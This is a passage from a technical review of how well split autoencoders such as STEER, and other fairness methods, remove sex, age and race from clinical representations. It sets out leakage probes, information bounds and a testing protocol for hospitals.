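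In the best runs, the split added 0.04 to 0.07 to a SOFA error of 1.69, a clinically small increase. Liao and Voldman consider an error between 1 and 2 reasonable because clinical guidelines typically work with SOFA differences of about 2 points. The difference between reference networks was nearly as large as the increase from the split. The 1.69 comes from the convolutional network, the best of the three architectures on this task, while the LSTM had an error of 1.72. Compared with the LSTM, the split for age added only 0.01.

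All these results use binary labels, which Liao and Voldman call an over-simplification. Because the age label only divides patients at 67, training pushes b to distinguish a 50-year-old from an 80-year-old but does little to make it distinguish a 70-year-old from a 90-year-old, and that finer information may stay in z. The race test excludes the 24 percent of the sepsis cohort not recorded as Black or White, including Asian and Hispanic patients and those of unknown race.

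### The weight on the clinical task

When θ rose from 1 to 5, the SOFA error fell by 0.13 to 0.17 for all three attributes, and the AUC from b fell by 0.007 to 0.020. Liao and Voldman interpret this as a tradeoff between utility and disentanglement. The drop in error is clear. For sex, the 95 percent interval moved from 1.87–1.96 to 1.74–1.83. The drop in AUC is less certain. The changes are much smaller than the intervals around them, which are about 0.05 wide for sex and age and 0.1 for race, and only their shared direction suggests a real effect.

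At θ = 10 the pattern no longer held. For sex, the error fell a little further, to 1.73, and the AUC hardly changed. For race, the error did not change, but the AUC dropped to 0.683. For age, the error rose from 1.74 to 1.87, with intervals that do not overlap, and the AUC rose slightly. Under a tradeoff, both should have fallen, because doubling the weight on the forecast should make the forecast better and b worse.

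Liao and Voldman do not discuss the age result. The most likely explanation is unstable training, because the autoencoder and the shuffling classifier train against each other and a run can settle on a poor solution. Locatello and colleagues found that the random seed alone had a large effect on autoencoders for images, and the STEER experiments were not repeated with different seeds. The published intervals probably reflect the choice of test patients, not variation between training runs. If one unlucky run can add 0.13 to the error, chance could also have widened or narrowed the gap of 0.04 to 0.07 between the split and the reference.

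Dividing the autoencoder terms by T improved both the error and the AUC for sex and age. For race, the AUC rose from 0.716 to 0.755, the largest gain of the three, but the error also rose, from 1.75 to 1.76.

Because γ stayed at 0.5, raising θ also weakened the total correlation penalty relative to the clinical loss. Some of the improvement in the forecast at larger θ may therefore have come from a less complete separation.

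### Three attributes at once

A hospital that wants to hide sex, age and race together needs all three in b. For this case Liao and Voldman varied α, the weight on predicting the attributes from b.

| α | SOFA error from z | Sex: AUC from b | Age: AUC from b | Race: AUC from b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.90 | 0.752 | 0.764 | 0.747 |
| 2 | 2.09 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.769 |
| 5 | 2.91 | 0.761 | 0.804 | 0.775 |

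Even at the lowest α, the forecast error was 0.21 above the reference, three to five times the increase in the best single-attribute runs. But the comparison may not be fair, because Liao and Voldman do not state which θ they used for the three-attribute runs. With a single attribute and θ = 1, the error was 1.91. Hiding two more attributes did not raise the error if the three-attribute runs also used θ = 1, but raised it by about 0.15 points if they used θ = 5.

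The AUCs for sex and age were lower than in every single-attribute run, while the AUC for race was about as high as in the best one. One possible cause of the lower AUCs is that the penalty also pushes the sensitive latents to be independent of one another, which conflicts with accurate prediction if, for instance, older patients in the cohort are more often women.

Raising α from 0.5 to 2 increased the AUC by 0.02 to 0.04 and the error by 0.19 points. Raising it from 2 to 5 increased the error by another 0.82 points but barely changed the AUC, which fell slightly for sex and age and rose by 0.006 for race. Liao and Voldman's observation that a larger α raises both the error and the AUC is therefore true only of the first step.

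The error of 2.91 at α = 5 is very large. The published distribution of SOFA scores in the cohort implies that a forecast giving every patient the average score would be wrong by a little over 3 points, so z was hardly more useful than no information about the patient. The error at α = 2 already exceeds the 2 points that guidelines treat as meaningful.

The term that α controls involves only b, so it must harm the forecast indirectly. The shared encoder has limited capacity, and a large α may leave less of it for the forecast. Alternatively, as b matches the attributes more closely, the penalty that keeps z independent of b may remove more information that the forecast needs. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

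### The reference model

The baseline for STEER's SOFA error is a network that forecasts directly from the time series. Unlike the baseline, STEER uses a different encoder, compresses the record into a limited number of noisy latents, has to reconstruct the record from them, and separates z from b. The 0.04 to 0.07 increase in error combines the effects of all four differences, and only the last is due to hiding the attribute.

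A better reference would be the same autoencoder without the split, trained with the same θ and β but with α and γ set to zero, and used to forecast SOFA from all its latents. The difference between this model and the direct network would measure the performance lost to compression, and the difference between this model and STEER would measure the loss from separation. Creager and colleagues did compare their model with other autoencoders, so every model in their comparison lost some performance to compression.

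Compression and the balance of weights may account for much of the loss in accuracy. At θ = 1 the error was 1.91 whether the model was separating sex, age or race. The three attributes are unlikely to be equally useful for forecasting organ failure, so the errors should differ if removing them were the main cause of the loss. This evidence is indirect, and the equal errors would also be consistent with a split that removed very little from z in any of the three cases.

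Liao and Voldman note that the direct models beat STEER on every measure and take this as a sign that the two goals are entangled. This is weak evidence, because a model that compresses its input and is trained for several goals will usually do worse on each than a model trained for that goal alone, even when the goals are unrelated.

The reference AUCs may also not be comparable with the split's. For sex and age, their 95 percent intervals are only 0.006 wide, against about 0.05 for the split. By a standard approximation, an interval that narrow requires at least 45,000 independent test cases, but the whole MIMIC-IV cohort has only 38,766 stays. The reference models probably made a prediction for every hour of every stay, with each hour scored as a separate case, while the split's AUCs counted each stay once. If so, the figure of 90.6 to 96.0 percent compares AUCs calculated in different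 ways. It is unclear, too, whether the reference AUCs come from the sepsis patients or the full cohort. This matters most for race, which was harder to predict from the hidden layers of SOFA models trained on sepsis patients (0.767 to 0.780) than from those trained on everyone (0.789 to 0.807).

### Mortality, eICU and later work

Liao and Voldman also applied STEER to mortality prediction and to eICU, and they cite both as evidence that the method is widely applicable. They report those results only in supplementary tables. The results in the main text support the narrower claim that the split works moderately well for one forecasting task on sepsis patients at one Boston hospital.

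The other two tests also matter to a hospital considering the method. Mortality is a harder test of the split than SOFA in one respect, because older patients die more often and a z without age loses a useful predictor. Probes trained on MIMIC-IV detected a much weaker sex signal in eICU when applied without retraining. A split trained in Boston might therefore leave part of the attribute in z at another hospital, where the same measurements relate to sex differently. Reusing the Boston model on eICU would test this, but the main text does not specify whether the experiment did so or trained a new model.

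In *Learning Patient Static Information from Time-series EHR*, an earlier version that called the model TIMESPAN, Liao and Voldman (2023) wrote that users could easily modify the representations to "eliminate" the influence of sensitive information. In the 2024 article, they changed "eliminate" to "mitigate". The main tables for the split are identical in both versions, and they support "mitigate" better.

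The same experiments appear in Liao's May 2024 MIT doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning for Sepsis Prognosis*, so the thesis is not an independent test of the split. Liao describes the aim as clinical prediction that is "minimally based on patient-sensitive information", which is again a weaker aim than complete removal. The thesis adds a method for explaining which features matter when a model encodes sensitive information, a question the article had left open.

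No other group seems to have replicated the STEER results on health records. Later variational autoencoders also split clinical time series into blocks, for example one each for a patient's fixed characteristics, the trend of the illness, and acute events. These splits are meant to make the model easier to interpret, so developers don't need to discard the block of fixed characteristics or show that the other blocks are free of them.

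## How to test whether the attribute is gone

A split has failed if someone can still predict the attribute from z. The direct test is to train a probe on z, but the main text of the STEER article reports no such probe. Creager and colleagues had already published a fuller testing scheme with the Flexibly Fair VAE, and that scheme works for any model that divides its latents into two blocks.

### Testing both blocks

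Creager and colleagues divide their data into a training set and an audit set. They train the encoder on the training set, freeze it, run the audit set through it, and train small neural networks on the latents that come out. One network predicts an outcome, which gave the fairness and accuracy results on images and neighbourhoods. Two more predict the attribute:

- In the predictiveness test, the network receives only bⱼ. If it predicts aⱼ well, then bⱼ holds the attribute.
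- In the leakage test, the network receives everything except bⱼ. If it predicts aⱼ well, deleting bⱼ did not remove the attribute.

The leakage test uses z alone when the model has one sensitive attribute, and adds the latents for the other sensitive attributes when it has several, because recipients may get those too. For example, a user who deletes sex but keeps age passes on both z and the age latent, which together may reveal sex even if neither does alone.

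Creager and colleagues use "disentanglement" for the leakage test, while Liao and Voldman use it for the predictiveness test. A reader who knows the earlier paper could therefore mistake STEER's high AUCs for a sign that z is free of the sensitive attribute.

Creager and colleagues score both tests by cross-entropy instead of AUC, which permits a statement about mutual information. If r is the part of the representation under test and L is the probe's average cross-entropy on new records, then

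I(a; r) ≥ H(a) − L

Here H(a) is the entropy of the attribute, which is one bit when its two values are equally common. In that case, a probe with a loss of 0.8 bits proves that r holds at least 0.2 bits about the attribute. A loss of one bit does not prove that r holds none, because a better probe might have a lower loss. A leakage test can therefore show that a split failed, but a null result is only evidence that it worked. That evidence is stronger when the tester has searched more thoroughly for a better probe.

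It also isn't obvious what score a clean representation should get. In the DSpritesUnfair images, shape correlates with horizontal position, so a representation that keeps position reveals something about shape. Creager and colleagues measured how well a classifier could predict shape from the five other true factors alone, and used its loss as a reference. Even with α = 0, shape was slightly harder to predict from the remaining latents than from those factors. Hospitals cannot compute this reference, because nobody knows all the true factors behind a patient's record. The nearest substitute is to test how well the attribute can be predicted within each group of patients who share an outcome.

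### When an independent z is a clean z

If b contains all the information that the record x has about the attribute a, then any z that is independent of b is also independent of a. Formally, the condition is p(a | x) = p(a | b), meaning that once b is known, the rest of the record does not change the probability of a.

The proof takes three steps. The encoder computes z from x and random noise, so z can carry no information about a that x lacks. Given b, then, z does not change the odds either:

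p(a | z, b) = p(a | b)

To get the odds from z alone, average over the values of b that go with that z:

p(a | z) = Σ p(b | z) p(a | b)

If z and b are independent, p(b | z) is simply p(b), and the sum becomes Σ p(b) p(a | b) = p(a). Knowing z leaves the odds where they were, so z and a are independent. (For a continuous b, the sum becomes an integral.)

No trained model meets either condition exactly, but the same reasoning gives a bound on the damage:

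I(a; z) ≤ I(z; b) + [ I(a; x) − I(a; b) ]

The information z carries about the attribute a is at most the dependence between the blocks, I(z; b), plus the shortfall in b, which is the information about a that the record has and b lacks. This holds because z cannot carry more information about a than about a and b jointly. The joint information is the sum of I(z; b) and what z adds about a once b is known. That addition cannot exceed the shortfall, which is what the whole record adds. The weights γ and α act on the dependence and the shortfall, respectively.

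The earlier example, in which b and z are independent standard normal numbers and a is 1 whenever b + z is positive, shows how much a shortfall can hide. For a patient with a given z, a is 1 when b exceeds −z, which happens with probability Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Call this probability u. Across all patients, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Patients with a = 1 tend to have high values, with density 2u, and patients with a = 0 tend to have low ones, with density 2(1 − u). The chance that a random patient with a = 0 falls below a given u is 2u − u². The AUC of z is the chance that a random patient with a = 1 has the higher value:

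AUC = ∫₀¹ 2u (2u − u²) du = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

By symmetry, b has the same AUC as z. The predictiveness test would give b a score of 0.83, about what STEER's b reached for sex. The total correlation is exactly zero, so even a perfect shuffling classifier would detect no dependence between the latents. Yet after the user deletes b, z predicts the attribute as well as b did. Each latent alone holds 0.28 bits of information about a, and the two together hold the full bit. *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models* (2019) makes the related point that, in models trained without labels, latents with zero total correlation can reproduce the data perfectly and still mix up the true factors.

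In this example b holds much less information about a than the record x, which determines a completely. The gap is smaller in STEER, but b still predicted race less well than the raw series did. Suppose that the two racial groups are equally common, that b and z follow bell curves of the same shape in each group, and that b and z are uncorrelated over the whole cohort. If b and z together predict race as well as the raw series did (an AUC of 0.833) and b alone reaches 0.755, as in STEER's best run, then by a rough calculation z alone reaches about 0.70. The real z may hold much less, because the encoder may have lost the missing information, and the two published AUCs may not count cases in the same way. Only a probe on z would show how much information about race it holds.

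### The strength of the probe

A linear probe would miss an attribute that z encodes as, say, "both of these latents are high or both are low", but a neural network with hidden layers can learn this pattern.

The difference can be very large. In *FairSplit*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers with a split much like STEER's but without an autoencoder. A learned mask assigns each number in the representation to a Fair Space, which the classifier uses, or to a Sensitive Space, which it ignores. During training, a penalty discourages statistical dependence between the Fair Space and the attribute. The researchers then froze the models and trained two probes on the Fair Space, one a logistic regression, which is linear, and the other a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. They scored the probes by balanced accuracy, which is the average of each group's share of correct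 answers.

| Data set | Guessing | Linear probe on Fair Space | Nonlinear probe on Fair Space | Nonlinear probe on an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 50 | 60.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
| UTKFace (photographs, three racial groups) | 33 | 48.9 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| COMPAS (criminal defendants, four groups) | 25 | 25.3 | 35.2 | 48.5 |

On COMPAS, an auditor using only the linear probe would have concluded that the attribute was gone. On Adult, the nonlinear probe recovered the attribute almost as well as it did from an unprotected model. The gap between the two probes was even wider for celebrity photographs processed by a large pretrained image model. The linear probe identified the person's sex with 50 to 64 percent balanced accuracy, depending on the task, and the nonlinear probe with 89 to 97 percent.

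Shkabrii and colleagues trained with a type of penalty that can detect nonlinear dependence, so the result isn't simply due to choosing the wrong penalty. More likely, the penalty was too weak to remove all the dependence because it was estimated on small batches and traded off against accuracy. They describe their method as reducing linear dependence, not as removing the attribute.

Defeating the adversary during training is also poor evidence that the attribute is gone. In adversarial training, a second network tries to predict the attribute while the encoder learns to make it fail. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) trained models this way, then fitted a new logistic regression to the finished representation. The regression still recovered a considerable amount of the attribute signal, because the encoder had learned to defeat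 only the adversary it was trained against. Strengthening the adversary lowered the regression's score only in some cases. The paper notes that Elazar and Goldberg had reported the same failure. The shuffling classifier in the Flexibly Fair VAE and STEER is also an adversary of this kind, although it tries to detect b in z, not a.

Recipients of a representation can use any model they like. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, warned that recipients may recover the attribute if their models are more powerful than the ones the developer used to hide it, which also makes it harder for regulators to certify the data. Because training a nonlinear probe takes minutes, the possibility that a very powerful probe finds patterns no realistic recipient would find offers little reassurance about privacy.

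### An audit by automated search

A probe chosen by hand may be too weak to detect the attribute. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) instead chose probes with automated machine learning (AutoML), software that tries many kinds of model with many settings and keeps the best. They found that earlier studies trained different numbers of classifiers and did not always report the settings, which made results hard to compare.

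In one study, researchers tested eight methods for removing a sensitive attribute on six data sets common in fairness research. For each pairing of method and data set, they randomly split the data into training and test records 15 times. For each split, they searched 100 combinations of settings for the most accurate model, then retrained that model from scratch 11 times, raising the weight on fairness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Each time, they extracted the second-to-last layer as the representation, trained AutoML to predict the attribute from it, and scored the predictions on the test records. This took about 225,000 model fits and another 110,000 by AutoML.

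Four of the eight methods add randomness to the representation or round it to a few values (two of them are variational autoencoders). For these four, AutoML's AUC fell toward 0.5 as the weight on fairness rose. The other four compute an exact, unrounded output from each input, and for them AutoML's AUC stayed well above chance at many or all weights. One of these is a classifier with adversarial training, the usual choice in this field.

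All eight methods looked about equally fair when judged by their decisions. On COMPAS, the adversarial classifier gave the groups similar rates of favourable predictions, but its representation still revealed the attribute. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that when attribute and outcome are correlated, a model that predicts the outcome badly will treat the groups alike for that reason alone. The Flexibly Fair VAE's main results are demographic parity gaps, which can be small even when z still reveals the attribute.

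The audit has limits as evidence about patient records. Its data sets are tables without a time dimension, and none of the eight methods divides its latents into b and z. AutoML was also trained on representations of the same records as the encoder. If the encoder hides the attribute better in records it was trained on, AutoML had less of the attribute to learn from, and leakage for new records would be higher than the audit found.

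### Why deterministic networks keep information

Cerrato and colleagues have a theoretical explanation for the result. A deterministic network always gives the same output for the same input. Suppose that each layer is also one-to-one, so that two different records never produce the same output. Then someone could in principle work backwards from any layer to the record, and no information has disappeared:

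I(a; z) = I(a; x)

This holds however small the layer is and whatever the training objective. Training can move men's and women's records closer together, which makes them harder for a probe to distinguish, but the information is still there for a better probe to find.

The theorem does not apply to three kinds of network. Some use ReLU activations, which are not one-to-one because they turn every negative number into zero. Others round their values, which can give different records the same representation, and every computer rounds to some extent. Others add noise, so the same record can produce different representations. These networks can still retain the attribute, and an adversarial classifier with ReLU activations also failed to remove it consistently.

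The theorem is narrower than it seems, because its proof assumes that the layer keeps all records distinct, and a one-to-one activation does not guarantee this. The layer first multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. If a record consists of creatinine and heart rate, and every weight on creatinine is zero, patients who differ only in creatinine produce the same output, and the difference cannot be recovered. Training rarely brings a weight to exactly zero, though, and a probe can magnify the information that a tiny weight preserves. The theorem therefore fits the experiments as a description of what usually happens.

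### Averages, draws and repeated draws

A variational autoencoder adds noise to z, so the theorem does not apply to its random draws, but it is relevant to the means, which the encoder computes without noise. This fits Creager and colleagues' finding that predictors trained on the means for celebrity photographs were much less fair.

Testing random draws of a latent for leakage can understate how much its mean reveals. Suppose a single latent has a mean of 0.3 for every man and −0.3 for every woman, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. One draw predicts sex with an AUC of only 0.66, so a test on draws would find a modest leak. But the mean predicts sex perfectly, so anyone who received the means could determine every patient's sex.

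Even a recipient who gets only draws may be able to remove the noise by averaging them. In the same example, averaging five independent draws gives an AUC of 0.83, and averaging 50 gives an AUC above 0.99. *FairNVT* (2026), which protects image classifiers by adding noise to the sensitive part of the representation, tested this attack with 5 and 50 noisy copies of the same image. Averaging made the attribute easier to recover, as did stronger probes with 3 and 10 hidden layers, although the attribute remained substantially less predictable than it might have been.

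The problem is more pressing for hospital time series because STEER's hourly latents provide repeated draws. If the noise differs from hour to hour, a recipient can average it away over the 72 draws in a 72-hour stay. A probe that receives only one hour at a time would badly understate the leak.

How a tester samples z also affects the probe's training. Creager and colleagues found that encoding each image once and reusing that sample made the networks overfit, so they drew a new sample for every batch. A probe that has memorised the noise in its training examples will do badly on new patients, and a tester could mistake that failure for evidence that z no longer contains the attribute.

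### Which patients, and how many of each

The probe must be tested on patients who were not in its training data, because it may memorise individuals and appear to show a leak that isn't there. The encoder should not have been trained on these patients either, since the total correlation penalty enforces independence only among the encoder's training patients. The data must also be split by patient rather than by stay. Many people in MIMIC-IV have several stays, and a probe could identify a returning patient from chronic kidney disease and an unusual heart rhythm, then predict the sex recorded for that patient in the training data.

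Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) followed these rules in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, an audit using hospital data. They studied a language model that summarizes hospital stays from MIMIC-IV discharge notes. Such systems often store a list of numbers for each note for later searching or monitoring, and they tested whether those numbers reveal the patient's race. They divided the notes by patient into about 193,000 for training, 22,000 for validation and 24,000 for testing. From these they drew smaller sets with equal numbers of notes from five racial groups, 20,000 notes for fitting probes and 2,500 for scoring them, so random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

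Balanced groups make a probe's accuracy easier to interpret. Of the sepsis patients recorded as Black or White in STEER's cohort, 90 percent are White, so a probe that always predicts "White" is 90 percent accurate without having learned anything. A probe that has learned a good deal may also score about 90 percent. Balanced accuracy and AUC can distinguish these probes because always predicting the larger group doesn't raise either score. The smaller group still limits precision. With 1,000 patients in each group, the 95 percent interval around an AUC of 0.5 runs from about 0.475 to 0.525, and it is noticeably wider with a few hundred in one group.

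Errors in the recorded attribute also make a leak look smaller. If they flip 10 percent of the labels at random and the groups are equal in size, a probe with a true AUC of 0.90 will appear to have an AUC of 0.82. Liu and colleagues caution that race fields in hospital databases are often incomplete and noisy, and record an administrative category.

### The numbers that leave the hospital

Liu and colleagues compared two ways of turning a note into one list of numbers. One takes the model's internal state at the last word of the input, and the other averages the states over all the words. They then trained the model to hide race in the last-word version. On that version, a linear probe scored 20.3 percent and a nonlinear probe scored 20.6 percent, and chance was well inside both intervals. On the averaged version of the same model, the linear probe still scored about 32 percent.

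The success on the last-word version is limited because the nonlinear probe had reached only 23.6 percent with an ordinary prompt and no special training, so there was little to hide. The comparison is still useful for split autoencoders, where the attribute can be tested for in the hourly latents, their average over the stay, or the hidden layers of any model that uses them. Failing to find the attribute in one of these is only weak evidence that it is absent from the others.

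The result also depended on when training stopped. The nonlinear probe scored 20.6 percent on the version saved after 1,200 steps and 22.8 percent on the version saved after 2,000 steps of the same run. Liu and colleagues therefore decided in advance to consider only versions on which a linear probe scored within 2.5 percentage points of chance for the validation patients. From those, they chose the version with the best summaries, and they used the test patients only after making that choice.

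The summaries also revealed patients' recorded race. A classifier identified the recorded group from the generated text 29.9 percent of the time, compared with 29.8 percent for summaries written by doctors. Removing an attribute from the stored representation does little for privacy if the same recipient gets the text.

### A protocol for a hospital

A hospital that wants to share z could test it as follows.

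1. Write down exactly what recipients will get: which latents, as means or as draws, for each hour or for the whole stay, and from which saved version of the model. Test that, along with any forecasts or text that will go with it.

2. Set aside a group of patients, with all their stays, before training the autoencoder. Divide them into one set for fitting probes, one for choosing the best probe, and one for scoring it.

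3. Predict the attribute from the raw series and from b, with the same probes and one prediction per stay in both cases. If b does clearly worse than the raw series, the missing information may be in z.

4. Predict the attribute from z. Use a logistic regression, neural networks of several depths and at least one model that reads all the hours together, or leave the search to AutoML. Report the highest score, because a recipient will use whatever works best.

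5. Check the probes on cases with a known answer. Train the same autoencoder with α and γ set to zero and run the probes on its z, where they should find the attribute easily. If they don't, they are too weak to clear the real z. Then shuffle the attribute labels among patients and repeat the leakage test, which should give an AUC near 0.5. A higher score points to an error, such as one patient appearing in two sets.

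6. Calculate a confidence interval by resampling patients, and compare its upper end with a limit set before the test. An interval that includes 0.5 is not enough, because a small test set produces a wide interval that includes almost anything.

7. Repeat the training and the test with several random seeds, since one run may have been lucky. Do the same for every attribute and combination of attributes that matters, and on records from another hospital if the model will be used there.

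8. Run the leakage test again separately among patients who died and patients who survived, because a z that predicts death will reveal something about age however well the split worked.

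## Other methods of removing the attribute

A hospital can run the leakage test on any representation, so it can compare the split autoencoder with other ways of removing an attribute. Some developers penalise differences between the groups' latents. Others train the encoder against a network that predicts the attribute, or give a classifier separate outputs for the disease and the attribute. A fourth approach uses a formula to edit the representation after training.

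Suppose a latent is 0 for every woman and either −1 or +1, with equal chance, for every man. Anyone who sees its value knows the patient's sex, but its average is 0 in both groups, so a method that compares only averages will miss the difference.

The broadest comparison on medical data uses chest X-rays. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect edema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, on CheXpert, a public set of about 224,000 X-rays. They then trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict sex from the representation. After ordinary training, the AUC was 0.840 for edema and 0.961 for sex. They compared 51 settings, each with one random seed, and call the comparison exploratory, so small differences between methods mean little. Sex is easier to predict from these X-rays than from intensive-care time series,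 where Liao and Voldman's direct model reached 0.857, so this is a hard test for removal methods.

### Matching the groups' distributions

Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, did without a block b. They gave the recorded attribute itself to both the encoder and the decoder. The basic objective for each record, which training maximises, is

E[ log p(x | z, a) ] − KL[ q(z | x, a) ‖ p(z) ]

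The decoder already has the patient's sex, so z does not need to carry it for reconstruction. The divergence term helps as well. Averaged over the patients in one group, it splits into two parts, just as Kim and Mnih's decomposition does for the whole cohort. The first is the mutual information between record and latents within that group, and the second is

KL[ q(z | a) ‖ p(z) ]

which is zero only if the group's latents follow the prior. If it is zero for men and for women, both groups have the same distribution and z is independent of sex. In a trained model the second part is rarely zero, because reconstruction pulls the latents away from the prior.

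This version is trained without the outcome, so when the attribute and the outcome are correlated, the representation may lose information needed to predict the outcome. Louizos and colleagues therefore added a classifier that predicts y from z, and a second layer of latents for the variation that y does not explain. But training the classifier favors keeping any information in z that predicts y, which can include age or sex, so the attribute can return to z.

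To keep it out, they added a penalty called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a measure of similarity between two patients' latents, such as k(u, v) = exp(−(u − v)²), which is 1 for identical values and close to 0 for distant ones. For sex, the penalty is

MMD = average k(man, man) + average k(woman, woman) − 2 × average k(man, woman)

If the groups have the same distribution, a man on average resembles a woman as much as he resembles another man, and the three terms cancel. In the invented example, the average similarity is 0.51 among men, 1 among women and 0.37 between the sexes, so the MMD is 0.77 even though the group averages are equal. With unlimited data, an MMD based on this kind of similarity is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

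In practice, the MMD has to be estimated from small batches during training. Louizos and colleagues used 100 records at a time and replaced the slow comparison of every pair of records with an approximation based on 500 random features. A batch of 100 drawn from the Black and White patients in STEER's sepsis cohort would contain about ten Black patients, too few for a precise estimate.

Their medical test used 147,473 entries from the Heritage Health Prize, a competition to predict from past records whether a patient would spend any days in hospital in the next year. Age was the sensitive attribute. Without the MMD penalty, both a logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, could predict age from z. With the penalty, the logistic regression did no better than chance, but the random forest still did better than chance.

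The same test shows little about how much clinical information is lost. Only 15 percent of the patients were admitted to hospital, and every model predicted "no admission" for everyone, so a z with no clinical information would have reached the same accuracy of about 85 percent. The benefit of the complete model was clearer on photographs of 38 faces under five directions of light, where the attribute to remove was the lighting. A classifier's accuracy on the lighting fell from 96 percent with the original images to about 50 percent with z, while accuracy on the person's identity rose from 78 to 85 percent. Lighting is unrelated to identity, so the model could remove it without losing information about identity.

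The method has two limitations for a hospital. The encoder takes the attribute a as an input, so staff must know each new patient's attribute to compute the representation. The Flexibly Fair VAE and STEER do not require this. Louizos and colleagues also predicted from random draws of z because they found that the noise helped to hide the attribute, and giving a recipient the means or repeated draws removes that protection.

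Parikh and colleagues found the same problem on X-rays. A variational model with an MMD penalty reduced the AUC for sex to between 0.502 and 0.536 when the probe received one draw per patient, with an AUC for edema of about 0.805. The model failed when the probes received the means or several draws. An MMD penalty without the variational part gave AUCs of 0.514 to 0.650 for sex and 0.802 to 0.819 for edema. Only one of its five settings, which compressed the representation to two numbers, met the study's standard for removal.

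Some of that improvement probably comes from the small size of the representation. As a control, Parikh and colleagues compressed the representation without any penalty on sex. The AUC for edema was 0.833, and the AUC for sex fell to between 0.554 and 0.803, depending on the setting. STEER's encoder also compresses, so a low leakage score for its z would not by itself show that the total correlation penalty had worked.

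Fair normalizing flows, a more elaborate form of matching, did better. They learn invertible transformations that bring the groups' distributions together. In their main X-ray experiment, Parikh and colleagues trained these flows with three random seeds after removing half of the women's positive images from the data. At the strongest setting, the AUC for sex fell from 0.978 to 0.623, while the AUC for edema fell only from 0.839 to 0.830. For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, the AUC for sex fell to 0.644 and the diagnostic AUC fell from 0.848 to 0.840.

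### Training against an adversary

Matching needs a formula for the difference between groups. Adversarial training replaces the formula with a network, the adversary, that tries to predict a from z. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the adversary lowers its own cross-entropy, L_adv. In the second, the encoder and a clinical predictor change so as to lower

L_clin − λ L_adv

The encoder is trained to improve the clinical prediction and worsen the adversary's prediction of the attribute, with the weight λ setting the balance between the two. After training, the encoder does not need the attribute label.

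In theory, training against an adversary targets the right quantity, I(a; z). The lowest cross-entropy any adversary can reach is H(a) − I(a; z), the entropy of the attribute minus what z reveals about it. If the adversary always reached that minimum, raising its loss would lower I(a; z) by the same amount. The result also would not depend on a sensitive block capturing everything about the attribute, as it does in the split autoencoder, because the adversary predicts a rather than b.

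A real adversary's loss stays above the minimum, and the encoder can raise that loss by widening the gap without removing any information. A linear adversary can do no better than guess on the invented latent, so its loss is already one bit, the highest value the encoder could be trained to reach, even though the latent completely determines sex. The age-prediction models described earlier had the same problem.

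Maximising the adversary's loss has another flaw. If the adversary learns that positive values mean "male", the encoder can flip the signs. The adversary is then confidently wrong and its loss is very high, but the attribute is as easy to recover as before. A common alternative trains the encoder to make the adversary assign equal probability to every group. Klein and Nabi (2025) warn in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* that in existing methods the predictor and the adversary often learn at different speeds, which weakens the protection.

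Klein and Nabi's own model combines adversarial training with a split representation. The encoder produces a part to keep and a part to discard. One predictor learns the outcome from the first part, and another learns the attribute from the second. Two adversaries try to predict the attribute from the first part and the outcome from the second. Klein and Nabi first train the encoder to separate the information, then add the adversaries. On the Adult census records, their model predicted the outcome with 85 percent accuracy, and the adversary predicted the attribute with 62 percent accuracy. The corresponding figures for the Variational Fair Autoencoder were 81 and 67 percent, which they took from earlier papers. Neither test involved patients.

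Models can infer a patient's age, sex, race and even identity from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. HospiMedica's *Privacy-Preserving AI Protects Sensitive Information in ECG Data* (2026) describes PP-VAE, a 2026 model from the University of Kansas. Fairuz Shadmani Shishir and colleagues trained this variational autoencoder with an adversary that suppresses demographic information. They used data from the university's medical center and validated the model on public datasets. The clinical targets were left ventricular ejection fraction (a measure of how well the heart pumps), left ventricular hypertrophy (a thickening of the heart muscle) and death within five years.

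Shishir told the university's news service that PP-VAE performed competitively with other models and revealed less biometric information (Lynch, 2026, *Researchers unveil method for safeguarding privacy of electrocardiograms*). Without figures, the reduction could be anything from slight to nearly complete. The reductions measured for adversaries on X-rays are mostly closer to slight.

Parikh and colleagues tested the domain-adversarial neural network, the standard method of this kind, at eight strengths and with five seeds. The AUC for edema was 0.842, as good as with ordinary training, but the AUC for sex was still 0.950. For cardiomegaly, the AUC was 0.842 and the AUC for sex was 0.947. Ordinary networks had AUCs for sex between 0.96 and 0.98, so the adversary removed very little information about sex. Using several adversaries at once lowered the AUC for sex to between 0.521 and 0.771,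 but also lowered the AUC for edema to between 0.812 and 0.828. The strongest of these settings met the study's standard on the test patients but not on the development patients.

### Two outputs with a penalty on their dependence

*Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) also splits the representation, but without an autoencoder. One network encodes the X-ray, and two small output networks, called heads, turn the result into a disease representation and a demographic representation, which correspond to z and b and have 128 numbers each. The disease head learns to predict the diagnosis, and the demographic head learns to predict age, sex and ethnicity. After training, the user discards the demographic head. Because the model doesn't have to reconstruct the image, z only needs to keep what helps with the diagnosis.

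Two penalties discourage dependence between z and b. The first works on individual numbers. For each disease class, it subtracts the class average from every number in z and b, then computes

(1/h²) × Σᵢⱼ ( Σₙ zₙᵢ bₙⱼ )²

where n runs over the patients in the batch, i and j over the numbers in z and b, and h is 128. If patients with a high zᵢ also tend to have a high bⱼ, the inner sum is large. Subtracting the class averages means that the penalty ignores differences between sick and healthy patients. But the inner sum is a covariance, so it detects only linear relations. If b simply recorded the patient's sex, the penalty for the invented latent would be zero.

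The second penalty compares distances. It lists how far apart every two patients are in z, does the same for b, and centres both tables so that every row and column averages zero. With A_z and A_b for the centred tables, the penalty is

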